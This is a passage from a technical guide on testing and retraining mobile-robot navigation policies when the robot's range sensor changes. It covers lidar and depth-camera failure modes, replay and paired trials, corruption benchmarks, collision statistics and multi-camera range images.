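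Most of these differences are too small to interpret. With 1,024 runs, chance can produce a gap of two to four points, depending on the success rate. Only the camera's lead in AbandonedCable and the lidar's lead beside walls are clearly larger. The average success rates are almost identical, at 95.46% for lidar and 95.36% for depth in the training environments, and 73.17% and 72.95% in the four realistic scenes. The lidar policy reached its goals 1.38 s sooner on average in the training environments, partly because it could detect side openings in a maze without turning to face them.

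The two policies also process their readings with different networks. This can matter more than the sensor, because an obstacle can appear in the readings without affecting the command. In *RangeNav*, a network compresses the lidar readings before the policy uses them. With the same lidar, the robot succeeded in 26.76% of runs among pits when this network had learned only to reconstruct the readings, and in 92.09% when it had also learned to label surfaces and predict a map of the ground.

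Mounting a sensor on a real robot can also reduce its field of view below what the data sheet lists. On the real robot in *RangeNav*, a payload box blocked part of the scan, so the software masked the rear 120 degrees.

Combining sensors can cover some of these gaps. *Autonomous Navigation System for Library Service Robot Based on Unitree Go2 Edu* (2026) reports that lidar alone missed low clutter in front of a legged robot, while a depth camera alone was limited by its narrow view between bookshelves. In dense, moving crowds, the robot had its highest success rate when it used both sensors.

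### Too close or too thin

Like depth cameras, lidars have a minimum range, which is 0.2 m for the one in *RangeNav*. Mounting the sensor at least its minimum range behind the bumper keeps the blind zone over the robot's own body, provided the body doesn't block the view.

Thin objects can slip between beams. If neighbouring beams are Δθ radians apart, the gap between them at distance r is about

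g = rΔθ

The warehouse policy receives one distance per degree, so neighboring beams are 8.7 cm apart at 5 m. A beam hits a 3 cm pole at that distance only about a third of the time. When the beams miss, the array contains the distance to the background instead. At 1.7 m the gap between beams is 3 cm, so at least one beam hits the pole. The robot then still has enough room to stop from 1.2 m/s.

A horizontal bar can be harder to detect with a 3D lidar, because its beams are often further apart vertically. Thirty-two beams spread evenly over 70 degrees are about 2.3 degrees apart. A 3 cm bar at the height of the sensor can stay between two of them until the robot is 0.76 m away, which is less than the 0.95 m it needs to stop from that speed.

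*Quadruped Obstacle Avoidance and Footstep Planning with Distributed Low-cost Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2026) found a similar weakness on a real legged robot. The robot's small sensors measured distance in so few directions that a table beside the course appeared on the map with incomplete edges, which contributed to some of the robot's failures. The sensors still captured the main obstacles well enough for cautious walking.

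### Glass and mirrors

A laser pulse that hits a window may pass through, bounce away or return too weakly to register. The lidar may then report the distance to a desk on the other side, and the robot drives towards it. *GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin et al., 2026) shows planned paths running through glass walls because of this error.

Time-of-flight cameras have similar trouble, and not only with glass. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (Pushparaju, Mattam and Arab, 2026) reports recordings from a corridor with polished floors and glass-walled rooms. On average, 45% of the camera's pixels read either 0 or more than 5 m, and the share rose to 78% in the worst stretch. These figures probably overstate the failures, since parts of a long corridor are more than 5 m away. Still, the camera kept running normally while much of the scene was missing from its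 images.

One remedy is to find the glass in a colour image and add it to the map, but a mistake there can block open floor. Guo and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a correct map:

- No miss: every map cell that contains glass is marked as occupied.
- No spill: every map cell that contains no surface is marked as free.

A miss can cause a collision, while a spill makes the robot stop or take a detour. A pane drawn at the wrong angle cuts across open floor. If one end of a 4 m pane is in the right place but the angle is off by 10 degrees, the other end is 4 sin 10° ≈ 0.7 m out of place.

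*GlassGuard* uses an image-recognition network to outline the glass. Frames return laser light more reliably than panes, so it then looks for the frame in the lidar data and proposes flat surfaces that fit. It independently estimates the pane's direction from the edges of the outline in the image, so it can reject proposals that don't match. As the robot moves, the software merges repeated detections and deletes panes that cross walkable floor or no longer line up with the glass in the image.

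Guo and colleagues tested the system on recordings of nine scenes, covering 2.1 km of driving. With an ordinary camera view, it mapped 82% of the glass at some point in the run, compared with 61% for the better of two earlier systems. It produced 16.7 false cells per frame, against 85.4 and 290.2 for the earlier systems. A panoramic camera raised the share of glass mapped to 85%.

High coverage of glass is not enough, because a map with many false cells can leave the planner without a route. MonoGlass3D, the earlier system with 290.2 false cells, mapped 98.1% of the glass within 2 m of the robot, compared with 89.1% for the panoramic *GlassGuard*. But *GlassGuard* still missed about a tenth of the nearest glass at a typical moment, even though the scoring accepted an error of one cell, or 1 m. It also needs about 0.74 s per frame, during which the warehouse robot would travel 0.9 m. *GlassGuard*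 makes collisions with glass less likely but can't be the only protection against them.

*Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a drone that checks suspected glass by touching it. A network marks possible panes in the colour image, and the depth readings around each frame give the pane's position. If the planned route crosses a suspected pane, the drone approaches at 0.2 m/s with two flexible sensors in front. Contact confirms the pane and corrects its position on the map. If the drone passes through the suspected pane's position without contact, it removes the pane from its list.

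In one real flight, the drone faced a sliding window whose left half was open. The network classified both halves as glass. The drone touched the right half, found nothing in the left half, and flew through the opening. A system relying on the camera alone would have treated the whole window as closed. In another flight, with glass blocking the whole room, the drone touched both panes and then hovered because no route remained.

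Chen and colleagues also compared three methods in a simulated tour of ten targets. Treating every suspected pane as solid gave an average path of 288.3 m. Learning about glass only by bumping into it averaged 248.9 m and 35.6 contacts, while deliberate touching averaged 159.7 m and 5.2 contacts. But the simulator supplied the glass detections, including false ones, so the test did not cover panes that the camera misses. The drone plans a touch only where it suspects glass, so it would hit an undetected pane at its normal speed of up to 1 m/s. Touching is also less suitable for heavy robots. At 0.2 m/s, the 895 g drone has about 0.02 J of kinetic energy, while a 500 kg pallet robot would have 10 J.

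Mirrors create false objects in lidar data as well as hiding real ones. If a robot is 2 m from a mirror and the mirror reflects a rack 3 m from the glass, the lidar reports 5 m, and the policy's input shows open floor where the mirror stands. A reflected pallet may also appear as an obstacle behind the mirror and make the robot stop unnecessarily. *MirrorGuard* (2026) points out that the coordinates of a reflected point do not show the path the light took.

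Wet floors and metal can produce such ghost points too, according to *Ghost-FWL* (2026). Software for stationary lidars can look for the real object that matches each ghost, but a moving lidar seldom records both at the same time.

### Sunlight, darkness and fog

A time-of-flight camera that works in sunlight in one outdoor view may still fail in another. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes one that had worked well in varying light when pointed up at the fruit canopy. When it was pointed at the posts and trunks that a vehicle must avoid, it returned no depth for some of them, although they were within range. If the software fills those pixels with the maximum distance, the vehicle drives into the posts.

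Lidars and time-of-flight cameras supply their own light, but a colour camera usually relies on light from its surroundings. In the dark, it still produces a full image with very low pixel values, and a depth estimator will generally assign a distance to every pixel. There are then no missing readings to indicate a problem. Replacing a lidar or time-of-flight camera with a colour camera therefore creates a new risk on the night shift that a daytime trial won't reveal.

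Fog weakens a lidar's echo on the way out and on the way back. *FogDrive* (2026) models the power received from distance R as

P ∝ exp(−2αR)

where α describes how strongly the fog blocks light. The densest fog in that dataset has a visibility of 50 m, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which makes α about 0.06 per metre. An echo from 25 m then keeps about 5% of its strength, while one from 3 m keeps about 70%. Such fog is a much bigger problem for a road vehicle than for a slow robot concerned with the next few metres.

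Fog also reflects the lidar's light. If this reflection is stronger than the echo from the obstacle, the lidar reports a false point close to the sensor and the robot is likely to stop. Otherwise, in the *FogDrive* model, the measured distance stays correct and only the echo gets weaker. *Fog-FWL* (2026) explains that a real lidar may discard a weak echo when it converts the signal into points. The obstacle can then be missing from the lidar's points, and the robot may drive on.

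Dust has similar effects at close range. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports that a nearby dust cloud can fill the output of a lidar set to keep only the strongest echo. Removing points with very weak echoes eliminated much of the dust while keeping traffic cones and a mannequin. The same filter could also remove dark objects that reflect little light, so an engineer should test it with the least reflective obstacle on the site.

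Counting valid readings is a poor test of whether a lidar still detects obstacles, because a valid reading may come from the wall behind the object. Chandra and colleagues recorded 2,025 scans of various objects, some of them through water mist, dust or a film over the lidar's window. Compared with clear conditions, the forward part of the scan kept 95.9% of its valid readings in mist, 92.6% in dust and 76.6% behind the film. But their check for nearby objects was also positive in all 147 scans with no target, because walls and furniture were close enough to trigger it.

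Smoke can also affect a policy through its goal input. In an outdoor test with smoke generators, *AF-RLIO* (2025) found that a common program for tracking position by lidar failed as soon as the smoke appeared. A policy that gets its goal direction from such a program could steer towards the wrong place.

Cameras can miss objects too. In simulated fog, *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) found that an object detector's confidence on colour images fell to zero at medium and long distances in almost every case. *Saranga* (2026) used ultrasound to fly a palm-sized drone among boxes in artificial fog. Ultrasound can also detect glass, but gives only a rough direction to the object.

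### Estimated depth with the wrong scale

A depth estimator can get every distance in a scene wrong even when it gets the shape of the scene right. Suppose it reports distances 30% too long. The warehouse robot, travelling at 1.2 m/s, should start to react 0.95 m from an obstacle, but it reacts when the estimated distance is 0.95 m and the true distance is 0.73 m. This 0.22 m error is larger than the 0.2 m safety margin, so the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.25 m/s. Distances that are too short would make the robot stop early or avoid gaps it could fit through.

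In *MonoMPC*, Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2025) compared estimated depth with lidar measurements on a wheeled robot among cardboard boxes. The estimated points were often well beyond the real boxes. The error also changed with the position of the boxes and the camera's view, so multiplying every distance by the same factor would not have fixed it.

They then gave the estimated points to the standard ROS navigation software, a hand-written planner. In 60 experiments with a speed limit of 0.5 m/s, the robot collided in 25% and got stuck in 51.6%. At 1 m/s, it collided in 48.3% and got stuck in 48.3%. The same sensor error therefore caused both kinds of failure, depending on where the false obstacles and false openings appeared.

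*MonoMPC* uses the estimated points as evidence about clearance instead of as exact positions. A network takes the points and a possible sequence of motion commands, and predicts a range for the smallest clearance along the way. It was trained with lidar measurements, so it could learn the depth estimator's typical errors. The planner then chooses commands with a low predicted risk. The robot collided in 6.6% of runs and never got stuck. When Sharma and colleagues removed the uncertainty from the prediction, the collision rate rose to 41.5%.

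Learning directly from images did not avoid the problem. NoMaD, a learned policy that turns colour images into motion, was trained further in similar surroundings but still collided in 81.6% of runs in a separate set of simpler tests. *MonoMPC* collided in 8.3% of runs in the same tests.

Error at close range depends on the estimator. Pushparaju and colleagues tested a large general-purpose estimator and several small ones between 0.3 and 1.0 m. The large one placed 70.7% of pixels within 25% of the true distance, with a typical error of 0.16 m. The best small one placed 8.83% within that margin, with a typical error of 1.64 m.

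That small estimator nevertheless guided a simulated robot down a corridor without a collision in 9 of 10 runs, the same result as with perfect depth. The corridor was straight, 12 m long and had no reflective surfaces, and only the starting position varied. An engineer who looked only at those ten runs would have approved an estimator that can overestimate the distance to an obstacle 0.5 m away by more than a metre.

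## Testing a policy after the sensor has changed

Ten runs down one straight corridor give a robot few chances to fail. A more demanding procedure has four steps, starting with one that needs no autonomous driving:

1. Replay recorded scenes through both sensors and compare the policy's commands.
2. Run paired trials, in which the old and new versions start from the same place with the same goal and obstacles.
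3. Corrupt the policy's input by degrees until the robot fails.
4. Drive slowly with an operator ready to stop the robot.

### Replaying recorded scenes

The engineer mounts both sensors on the warehouse robot, drives it around by hand, and records the output of both. The engineer then runs the policy on the recording twice, once with the lidar scans and once with the converted camera data, to get two commands for each moment. The next step is to sort the moments by how much the two commands differ and examine the largest differences, especially those where the policy braked with the lidar scans but not with the camera data. The average difference isn't very useful, because most of the recording is open aisle, where nearly any input produces a command to drive straight.

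The old sensor's readings aren't always correct. If the lidar missed a low box that the camera detects, the policy should slow down only when it runs on the camera's input, and that difference is an improvement. A policy with memory also has to process each recording from the beginning, because its commands depend on earlier frames.

Replay can expose wrong units, reversed beams and dangerous fill values without risking a crash, but it can't show where the new commands would have taken the robot, because the recording follows the original path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as one reason replay tests and driving tests of cars disagree. If the new sensor adds a turning error of 0.02 radians per second and nothing corrects it, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s will be ½ × 1.2 × 0.02 × 5² = 0.3 m off course after five seconds.

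*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) measured this problem with three steering networks in a simulated car. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree on every recorded image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the lane centre when the network drove. One of the networks passed the replay test in 75 of 90 scenarios but failed in 57 of those when it drove. It did not drive acceptably in any scenario where it had failed the replay test. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found that replay gave the more favourable result whenever the two tests disagreed. Failing the replay test is therefore a good reason to stop, but a policy that passes still needs to go through the next step.

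In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores for eight driving systems. The collision score from recorded scenes had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the score from simulated driving. This is limited evidence against testing on recorded scenes, because there were only eight systems, their collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, and the driving score also penalised slow driving.

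### Paired trials

In a paired trial, the engineer runs both versions from the same start to the same goal, with the obstacles in the same places. This is easiest in simulation, where the layout repeats exactly. On a real floor, the engineer can alternate which version goes first so that a draining battery or changing daylight affects both equally. Finke and colleagues used a similar design on their real robot.

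The usual analysis is McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both versions succeed or both fail. If the sensor made no difference, each of the other pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. Suppose that in 30 pairs only the old version succeeds 8 times and only the new version succeeds once. The chance of a split at least this uneven in nine tosses is

p = 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.04

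so the new sensor has probably made the robot worse.

A paired test needs fewer runs than an unpaired one, but still many. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference in success rate. That figure applies when the two policies have different outcomes in about 30% of pairs. If their outcomes differed in half the pairs, the engineer would need about 96 pairs. Without pairing, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs per policy, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning.

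Finding no significant difference in a small trial doesn't show that the two versions are equally safe. The engineer should decide beforehand how large a drop in safety would be unacceptable, then run enough pairs to rule out a drop that large.

Paired trials include the feedback that replay leaves out, because each version's steering affects what it senses next. But a simulated trial can only be as good as the simulated sensor, and it can't show whether either version would hit a glass wall unless a layout contains one.

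### Corrupting the input by degrees

A third test adds noise, gaps or blur to the policy's input in increasing steps, to find out how much worse the new sensor could get before the robot fails and whether it fails gradually or all at once. *DeRep* (2026), for example, tested policies in simulation with three levels each of random noise, missing pixels (1%, 5% and 10%) and coarser depth values (32, 16 and 8 levels). The missing pixels were scattered at random, which is easier for a policy to handle than the gaps a real camera produces. An engineer testing a sensor change should also remove whole patches, using the fill value that the real converter uses, and add delay.

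In 2021, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, in *ROBUSTNAV*, built a standard set of such tests for simulated apartments. One policy received colour images and the other also received depth. Both knew the position of their goal, and each made 1,100 runs per test. These are their success rates at the strongest settings:

| Change to the colour image | Colour only | Colour and clean depth |
|---|---|---|
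| None | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Out of focus | 75.9% | 99.1% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% |
| Field of view cut from 79° to 39.5° | 42.5% | 89.1% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested the type of network that processed the images on an ordinary image-recognition task. Speckle noise hurt performance on that task more than dirt on the lens did, but in navigation the dirt was worse. Testing only the vision component would therefore have been misleading about which fault matters more for navigation. The depth readings stayed clean throughout, so the right-hand column shows the benefit of a second, undamaged sensor but not the effect of faulty depth readings.

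Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *NavTrust*, filled that gap. They tested seven simulated agents, three of which follow written instructions and four of which search for objects. Eight corruptions affected the colour images: motion blur, low light with and without noise, lens dirt, flare, poor focus, a black spot over the centre, and frames that go completely black. Four others affected depth. To compare agents with different abilities, they used a retention score,

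R = (1/K) Σ (m_k / m_0)

where m_0 is an agent's success rate with clean input, m_k its success rate under corruption k, and K the number of corruptions. A score of 1 means that the agent lost nothing.

Poor focus, flare and lens dirt lowered success by 6 or 7% on average. Low light with noise was the worst corruption for agents that use only colour, lowering success by about 29% for one and 31% for another. VLFM, which searches for objects using depth and a network trained on images and text, had the highest retention score for colour corruptions, at 0.94.

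The depth results were much worse for some agents, including VLFM. The four agents that use depth had these success rates:

| Agent | Clean | Random noise on depth | Echoes from corners and shiny surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | 47% |
| L3MVN | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| VLFM | 50% | 0% | 27% |

Missing depth readings cut ETPNav from 56% to 37% and L3MVN from 50% to 25%. Rounding depth to coarser steps hardly affected L3MVN or VLFM and lowered WMNav by 4 points, but it cut ETPNav from 65% to 48% on a second set of instructions. The agent most robust to bad images, out of seven, can evidently still be useless when depth is noisy.

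The average can also obscure a severe loss under one corruption. L3MVN's retention score averages 0.56 over the four depth corruptions but is only 0.04 with random noise alone. An engineer should therefore look at the worst corruption the new sensor could plausibly produce, as well as the average.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the depth failures to a heavy dependence on accurate distances, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ETPNav chooses its waypoints from depth alone and random noise barely reduced its performance. How an agent processes depth may matter more. ETPNav passes it through a trained network, which can learn to smooth over noise, whereas a program that plots every pixel on an obstacle map can turn each bad pixel into a false obstacle.

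### Noise of 0.8 m at a distance of 4 m

*NavTrust* sets severity on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to compare with a camera's data sheet. Tan and Lam (2026), in *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters*, express their noise as a distance. Their system calculates an obstacle map from depth by ordinary geometry and uses three small networks for the rest of the task. The typical size of the added error, σ, grows with the square of the distance z, as it does for a stereo camera:

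| Noise setting | Error at 2 m | Error at 4 m | Tan and Lam | NavDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.02z² | 0.08 m | 0.32 m | 100% | 95% |
| σ = 0.05z² | 0.20 m | 0.80 m | 19% | 92% |
| σ = 0.05z², then filtered | | | 100% | 92% |

The percentages are shares of each system's clean success rate, measured in 101 simulated runs. NavDP is a much larger network that learns the whole task from images and depth. The smaller system went from no loss at one noise setting to almost complete failure at the other. Tan and Lam blame the obstacle map, and their explanation fits the pattern in *NavTrust*.

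The filter replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 by 3 block around it. If the errors in the nine pixels are independent, the median's error is about 0.41 times as large, so the filter reduces an error of 0.05z² to about 0.02z², a level at which the system's performance had not dropped. But real stereo errors often cover whole patches, where all nine pixels are wrong and so is their median. The filter can also delete a pole that is only one pixel wide. The engineer should test the filter on recordings from the actual camera before relying on it.

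Such a sharp drop can also fall between two test levels. This system would have passed a test at 0.02z² but done very badly in one at 0.05z², so testing at either level alone would have been misleading. With less severe noise modelled on an Intel RealSense D435, the system lost none of its success, while another planner, ViPlanner, lost about 70% of its success in cluttered scenes. Missing pixels had a milder effect. With 30% of the depth pixels removed, Tan and Lam's system kept 91% of the success it had with clean input, and NavDP kept 61%.

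### Simulated success and real failure

All these corruption results come from simulation. *NavTrust* includes a small test on a real robot, but only with corrupted colour images and instructions. Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* that simulated scores can be badly misleading. They sent a robot to find household objects in six real homes, with 60 runs for each of three systems. One system built a map from its camera images and used a learned module to decide where to explore. It succeeded in 81% of simulated runs and 90% of real ones. A version with a hand-written exploration rule succeeded in 78% of simulated runs and 80% of real ones. An end-to-end policy, which turns images directly into actions, fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in the real homes.

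The 77% and the 23% belong to different policies, however. The policy that scored 77% in simulation used the simulator's camera settings and failed all ten of its runs in a real home. The other policy's score fell from 48% in simulation to 23% across the six homes. Gervet and colleagues had retrained it for the real camera, whose field of view was 42 degrees instead of 79, and had given it an object-recognition network trained on real photographs. Across four versions of the policy, those with higher simulated scores did no better in the real home and often did worse, though this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive because each version had only ten real runs.

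Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end policy's failure to simulated images that don't look enough like real ones. The mapping system's exploration module works from a map instead of the images, so that difference doesn't reach it. Depth errors caused five of the mapping system's six real failures, for example when noise closed off a doorway on the map or a mirror added a second bed. These failures could not have been predicted in simulation, where depth readings were perfect. Training the end-to-end policy with the simulator's built-in depth noise made it perform worse in the real world.

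Later work has shown that policies trained in simulation can cope with real sensors if their input looks similar in both settings. *OpenBot-Fleet* (Müller, Brahmbhatt and colleagues, 2024) reduced each camera image to the outline of the visible floor. Its policy succeeded in 60% of runs in unfamiliar real environments, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and in 82.5% after further training in those environments. *RangeNav* transferred its policy to a real robot without further training, using the same kind of lidar image as in simulation. A simulated test still can't replace a real one, because the engineer has to check that the real inputs are similar to the simulated ones.

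### Driving slowly with an operator

The first real drives should take place in a closed area with foam or cardboard obstacles and nobody in the robot's path. The operator holds a stop button that cuts the motors without going through the policy. If the operator takes one second to react and the robot brakes at 1.6 m/s², a robot driving at 0.3 m/s travels another 0.33 m before it stops, while one driving at 1.2 m/s travels another 1.65 m.

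The engineer can start with an empty aisle, then add one obstacle at a time, including every kind that the new sensor might miss. After that, the robot should repeat the paired layouts from the simulation. These drives can reveal problems caused by reflections, vibration, sunlight and mounting errors that nobody thought to simulate.

Slow driving also hides some faults. At 0.3 m/s, an extra 0.1 s of delay adds only a quarter as much to the stopping distance as it does at 1.2 m/s, so a robot can pass the slow test and still hit something at normal speed. If a separate program limits the speed, the policy may also receive velocities that don't match its commands, a mismatch that may never have occurred in training. The engineer therefore has to raise the speed in steps and repeat the tests at each step.

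An operator can make a bad policy look good by stepping in early, so every intervention should count as a failure, even if the robot might have stopped by itself. Müller and colleagues recorded a collision whenever the bump sensor triggered or a user intervened for one, and they did not count any run with a collision as a success.

### Counting contacts as well as arrivals

Other studies are less strict. Gervet and colleagues allowed up to 20 collisions in a successful run. Their mapping system succeeded in 54 of 60 runs (90%), but only 6 of those 54 had no recorded collisions, and one had 14. They used lidar to detect collisions, so some of these may have been near misses. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) reports contact in 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs in simulation, depending on the agent.

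A policy can also collide much more often while its success rate barely changes. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues made their simulated robot drift to one side as it drove, the colour-only policy's success rate fell only from 98.8% to 95.7%, but the average number of blocked moves per run, mostly collisions, rose from 2.57 to 11.83.

Tan and Lam measured contact in 6,060 simulated runs, counting impacts above 15 newtons:

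| System | Success rate | Collisions per 10 m | Runs with an impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and Lam | 70.1% | 0.111 | 445 |
| NavDP | 73.8% | 0.200 | 579 |
| iPlanner | 59.9% | 0.173 | 463 |
| ViPlanner | 59.3% | 0.237 | 523 |

NavDP reached the most goals but also had the most runs with an impact. ViPlanner had the most collisions per unit of distance, partly because its runs were shorter. The success rates don't show these differences in collisions. The noise tests reported only success, so they can't show whether the robot crashed or just got stuck.

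Alongside the success rate, a test report should therefore give:

- the share of runs with any contact, separately for successful and failed runs
- contacts per 10 m or per hour
- the speed or force of the hardest contact
- the smallest clearance in each run
- the number of operator interventions and automatic protective stops
- the share of runs in which the robot got stuck.

The report also has to define contact. *MemVLN* (2026), which tested a walking robot, counts a run as a collision if the robot touched anything, whether or not the contact blocked it or ended the run. A bumper switch would not detect a shelf scraping the robot's mast.

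### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the robot has a probability p of colliding in any one run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Any higher collision rate would have produced a collision at least 95% of the time.

| Runs, all without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
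|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A policy that completes ten runs without a collision could still collide in one run out of four. After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the collision rate is 1%, which may still be too high. At that rate, a robot that makes 200 deliveries a day could have two collisions a day. According to *R-BED* (2026), a bound of one in a thousand requires 2,995 clean runs, which would take about 250 hours at five minutes each.

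If the robot collides and the engineer changes the converter, the count has to restart from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Leaving out the collision and keeping the earlier clean runs would make the bound meaningless.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble normal use. Runs on one site usually aren't independent, because they share the same floor, lighting, furniture and operator. If the robot can pass a rack once, it can probably pass it thirty times, so the last twenty-nine passes add little information. *MemVLN* reports 30 real-world runs for each version of its system, but these were six tasks repeated five times in one scene. When Gervet and colleagues tested in homes, the version with the hand-written exploration rule succeeded every time in one home and only about half the time in another.

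A rough correction divides the number of runs N by a factor that depends on how many runs share a layout, m, and how strongly their results are correlated, ρ:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 runs spread over 10 layouts and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of runs is 300 / 6.8 ≈ 44, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to about 6.6%. With three runs in each of 100 layouts, the effective number is about 214 and the bound is 1.4%. Moving the obstacles is therefore a better use of time than repeating the same run. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) shifted chairs and boxes between all its real trials so that the robot could not rely on a remembered layout.

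A hundred layouts in one warehouse share the same floor, windows and lamps. If one warehouse in ten has a glass partition that the new camera can't detect, 300 collision-free runs in a warehouse without such a partition won't reveal that failure. To make a claim about other warehouses, the engineer has to count each warehouse as one trial. Ten warehouses without a collision again give an upper bound of 26%, but this bound applies to the share of warehouses where a similar test would produce a collision.

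## Training policies to tolerate a different sensor

If the warehouse robot fails its tests with the new camera, the engineer can change the data that reaches the policy, change the policy, or do both. Six approaches are common, and some of them work well together:

| Approach | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Convert all sensors to one geometric form | both sensors measure distance, and their positions on the robot are known | can't restore what the new sensor misses |
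| Randomise the sensors in training | sensors differ across a fleet or will change again | slightly more crashes than a policy trained for one sensor |
| Drop sensors at random in training | the robot has several sensors and one may fail | lower performance when every sensor works |
| Learn a representation shared by two sensors | one sensor degrades in places where the other still works | more crashes with clean data |
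| Fill gaps from a second sensor | a depth sensor has holes and a colour camera covers the same view | false obstacles and wrong distances |
| Retrain for the new sensor | the change is known and permanent | a simulated model of the new sensor, and possible loss of older abilities |

Whichever approach the engineer chooses, the count of collision-free runs restarts from zero.

### One range image for every camera

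Rehberg and Alexis combined geometric conversion with randomised cameras on a drone. Their software accepts depth images from any number of cameras and processes them in four steps.

1. It turns each pixel into a point in the robot's frame, a step called unprojection. For a pixel (u, v) with depth d,

   p = R K⁻¹ (u, v, 1)ᵀ d + t

   where K describes the lens, and R and t are the camera's orientation and position on the robot.
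2. It converts the point p = (x, y, z) to a range r = √(x² + y² + z²), a horizontal angle and a vertical angle.
3. It sorts the points into a grid of 90 by 45 angular bins and keeps the nearest point in each. If the bins cover the whole sphere evenly, each is 4 degrees wide, or about 21 cm at a distance of 3 m.
4. It replaces r with 1/r, so that near obstacles have large values and 0 means free space.

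Suppose a camera sits 0.2 m in front of the robot's centre and points left, and its central pixel has a depth of 2 m. The point lies at x = 0.2 m and y = 2 m, so the range image shows an obstacle 2.01 m away, 84 degrees to the left. Another camera measuring the same point would fill the same bin. The conversion also keeps depth from being confused with range, because the range r is always calculated from the point's position.

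In the range image alone, a direction that no camera covers can still look like open space. Rehberg and Alexis therefore give the policy a validity mask, a second grid with 1 in each bin that received a measurement and 0 in the rest. On the warehouse robot, a mask with one entry per degree would contain about 90 ones and 270 zeros.

With a fixed set of cameras, the mask stays constant throughout a run, so it seems to record where the cameras point but not which pixels failed. A box closer than the camera's minimum range could still appear as free space in a direction marked as observed. An engineer who adopts the method should also clear the mask for failed pixels and include such gaps in training.

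During training, each simulated drone had between one and four cameras. The cameras could face any compass direction and tilt up or down by as much as 45 degrees, and their horizontal fields of view ranged from 50 to 131 degrees. The reward also used the mask, so the drone earned more for moving towards observed space, in proportion to the share of valid bins around its commanded direction.

Rehberg and Alexis then tested the policy in simulated rooms with 37 obstacles, changing the cameras and the obstacles for every run:

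| Cameras | Directions covered | Success | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 78% | 13% |
| 2 | 22% | 87% | 9% |
| 3 | 31% | 91% | 6% |
| 4 | 38% | 94% | 4% |
| 5 | 46% | 95% | 3% |
| 6 | 50% | 94% | 4% |
| 7 | 55% | 94% | 3% |

A drone navigation policy trained with at most four cameras worked just as well with five, six or seven. It could also run with a single camera without retraining, but the drone then crashed about three times as often as with four. In a test with two cameras, crashes rose as the cameras tilted away from the horizontal, and performance fell when their views overlapped heavily or the cameras faced opposite ways.

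This flexibility reduces performance. On eight fixed layouts, policies trained for a single layout succeeded in 95% of runs and crashed in 3%. The general policy succeeded in 93% and crashed in 5%, which is two-thirds more crashes.

### What the mask contributes

The policy's first layers compress the range image and mask into 128 numbers. During training, a second network tries to rebuild both grids from those numbers, and a reconstruction loss penalises its errors. This discourages the first layers from discarding details about obstacles and coverage. Rehberg and Alexis trained two further versions to test these parts:

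| Version | Success | Crashes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and reconstruction loss | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Neither | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Mask without reconstruction loss | 66% | 10% | 24% |

Adding the mask without the reconstruction loss lowered success from 76% to 66%. Crashes fell by two percentage points, but timeouts doubled. The policy may have learned to avoid unobserved directions without learning to turn and look at them, but this test isn't enough to confirm that.

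Rehberg and Alexis conclude that the mask and the reconstruction loss are both critical. Their results support using the two together, but are evidence against adding only a mask to an existing design. They did not test the reconstruction loss alone, so it could account for most of the improvement. All three versions also kept the mask in the reward, so even the policy without a mask input had trained under a reward that favoured observed space. Since they do not report the spread between training runs, a repeat could easily change the two-point difference in crashes.

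### Losing, swapping or misplacing a camera

In another simulated test, one camera failed partway through each run. The software removed that camera's readings and set its part of the mask to 0.

| Cameras at the start | Success, no failure | Success, one lost | Crashes, no failure | Crashes, one lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 74% | 9% | 15% |
| 3 | 91% | 85% | 6% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 92% | 4% | 5% |

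A drone that lost one of its two cameras did slightly worse than a drone that had only one from the start. On a real drone, Rehberg and Alexis switched in flight from one camera to another facing the opposite way. The drone stopped, turned about 180 degrees to point the working camera at the goal, and flew on.

These tests cover only failures that the software detects. If a camera freezes on its last image or reports maximum range everywhere, the mask stays at 1 and the policy treats the false readings as real.

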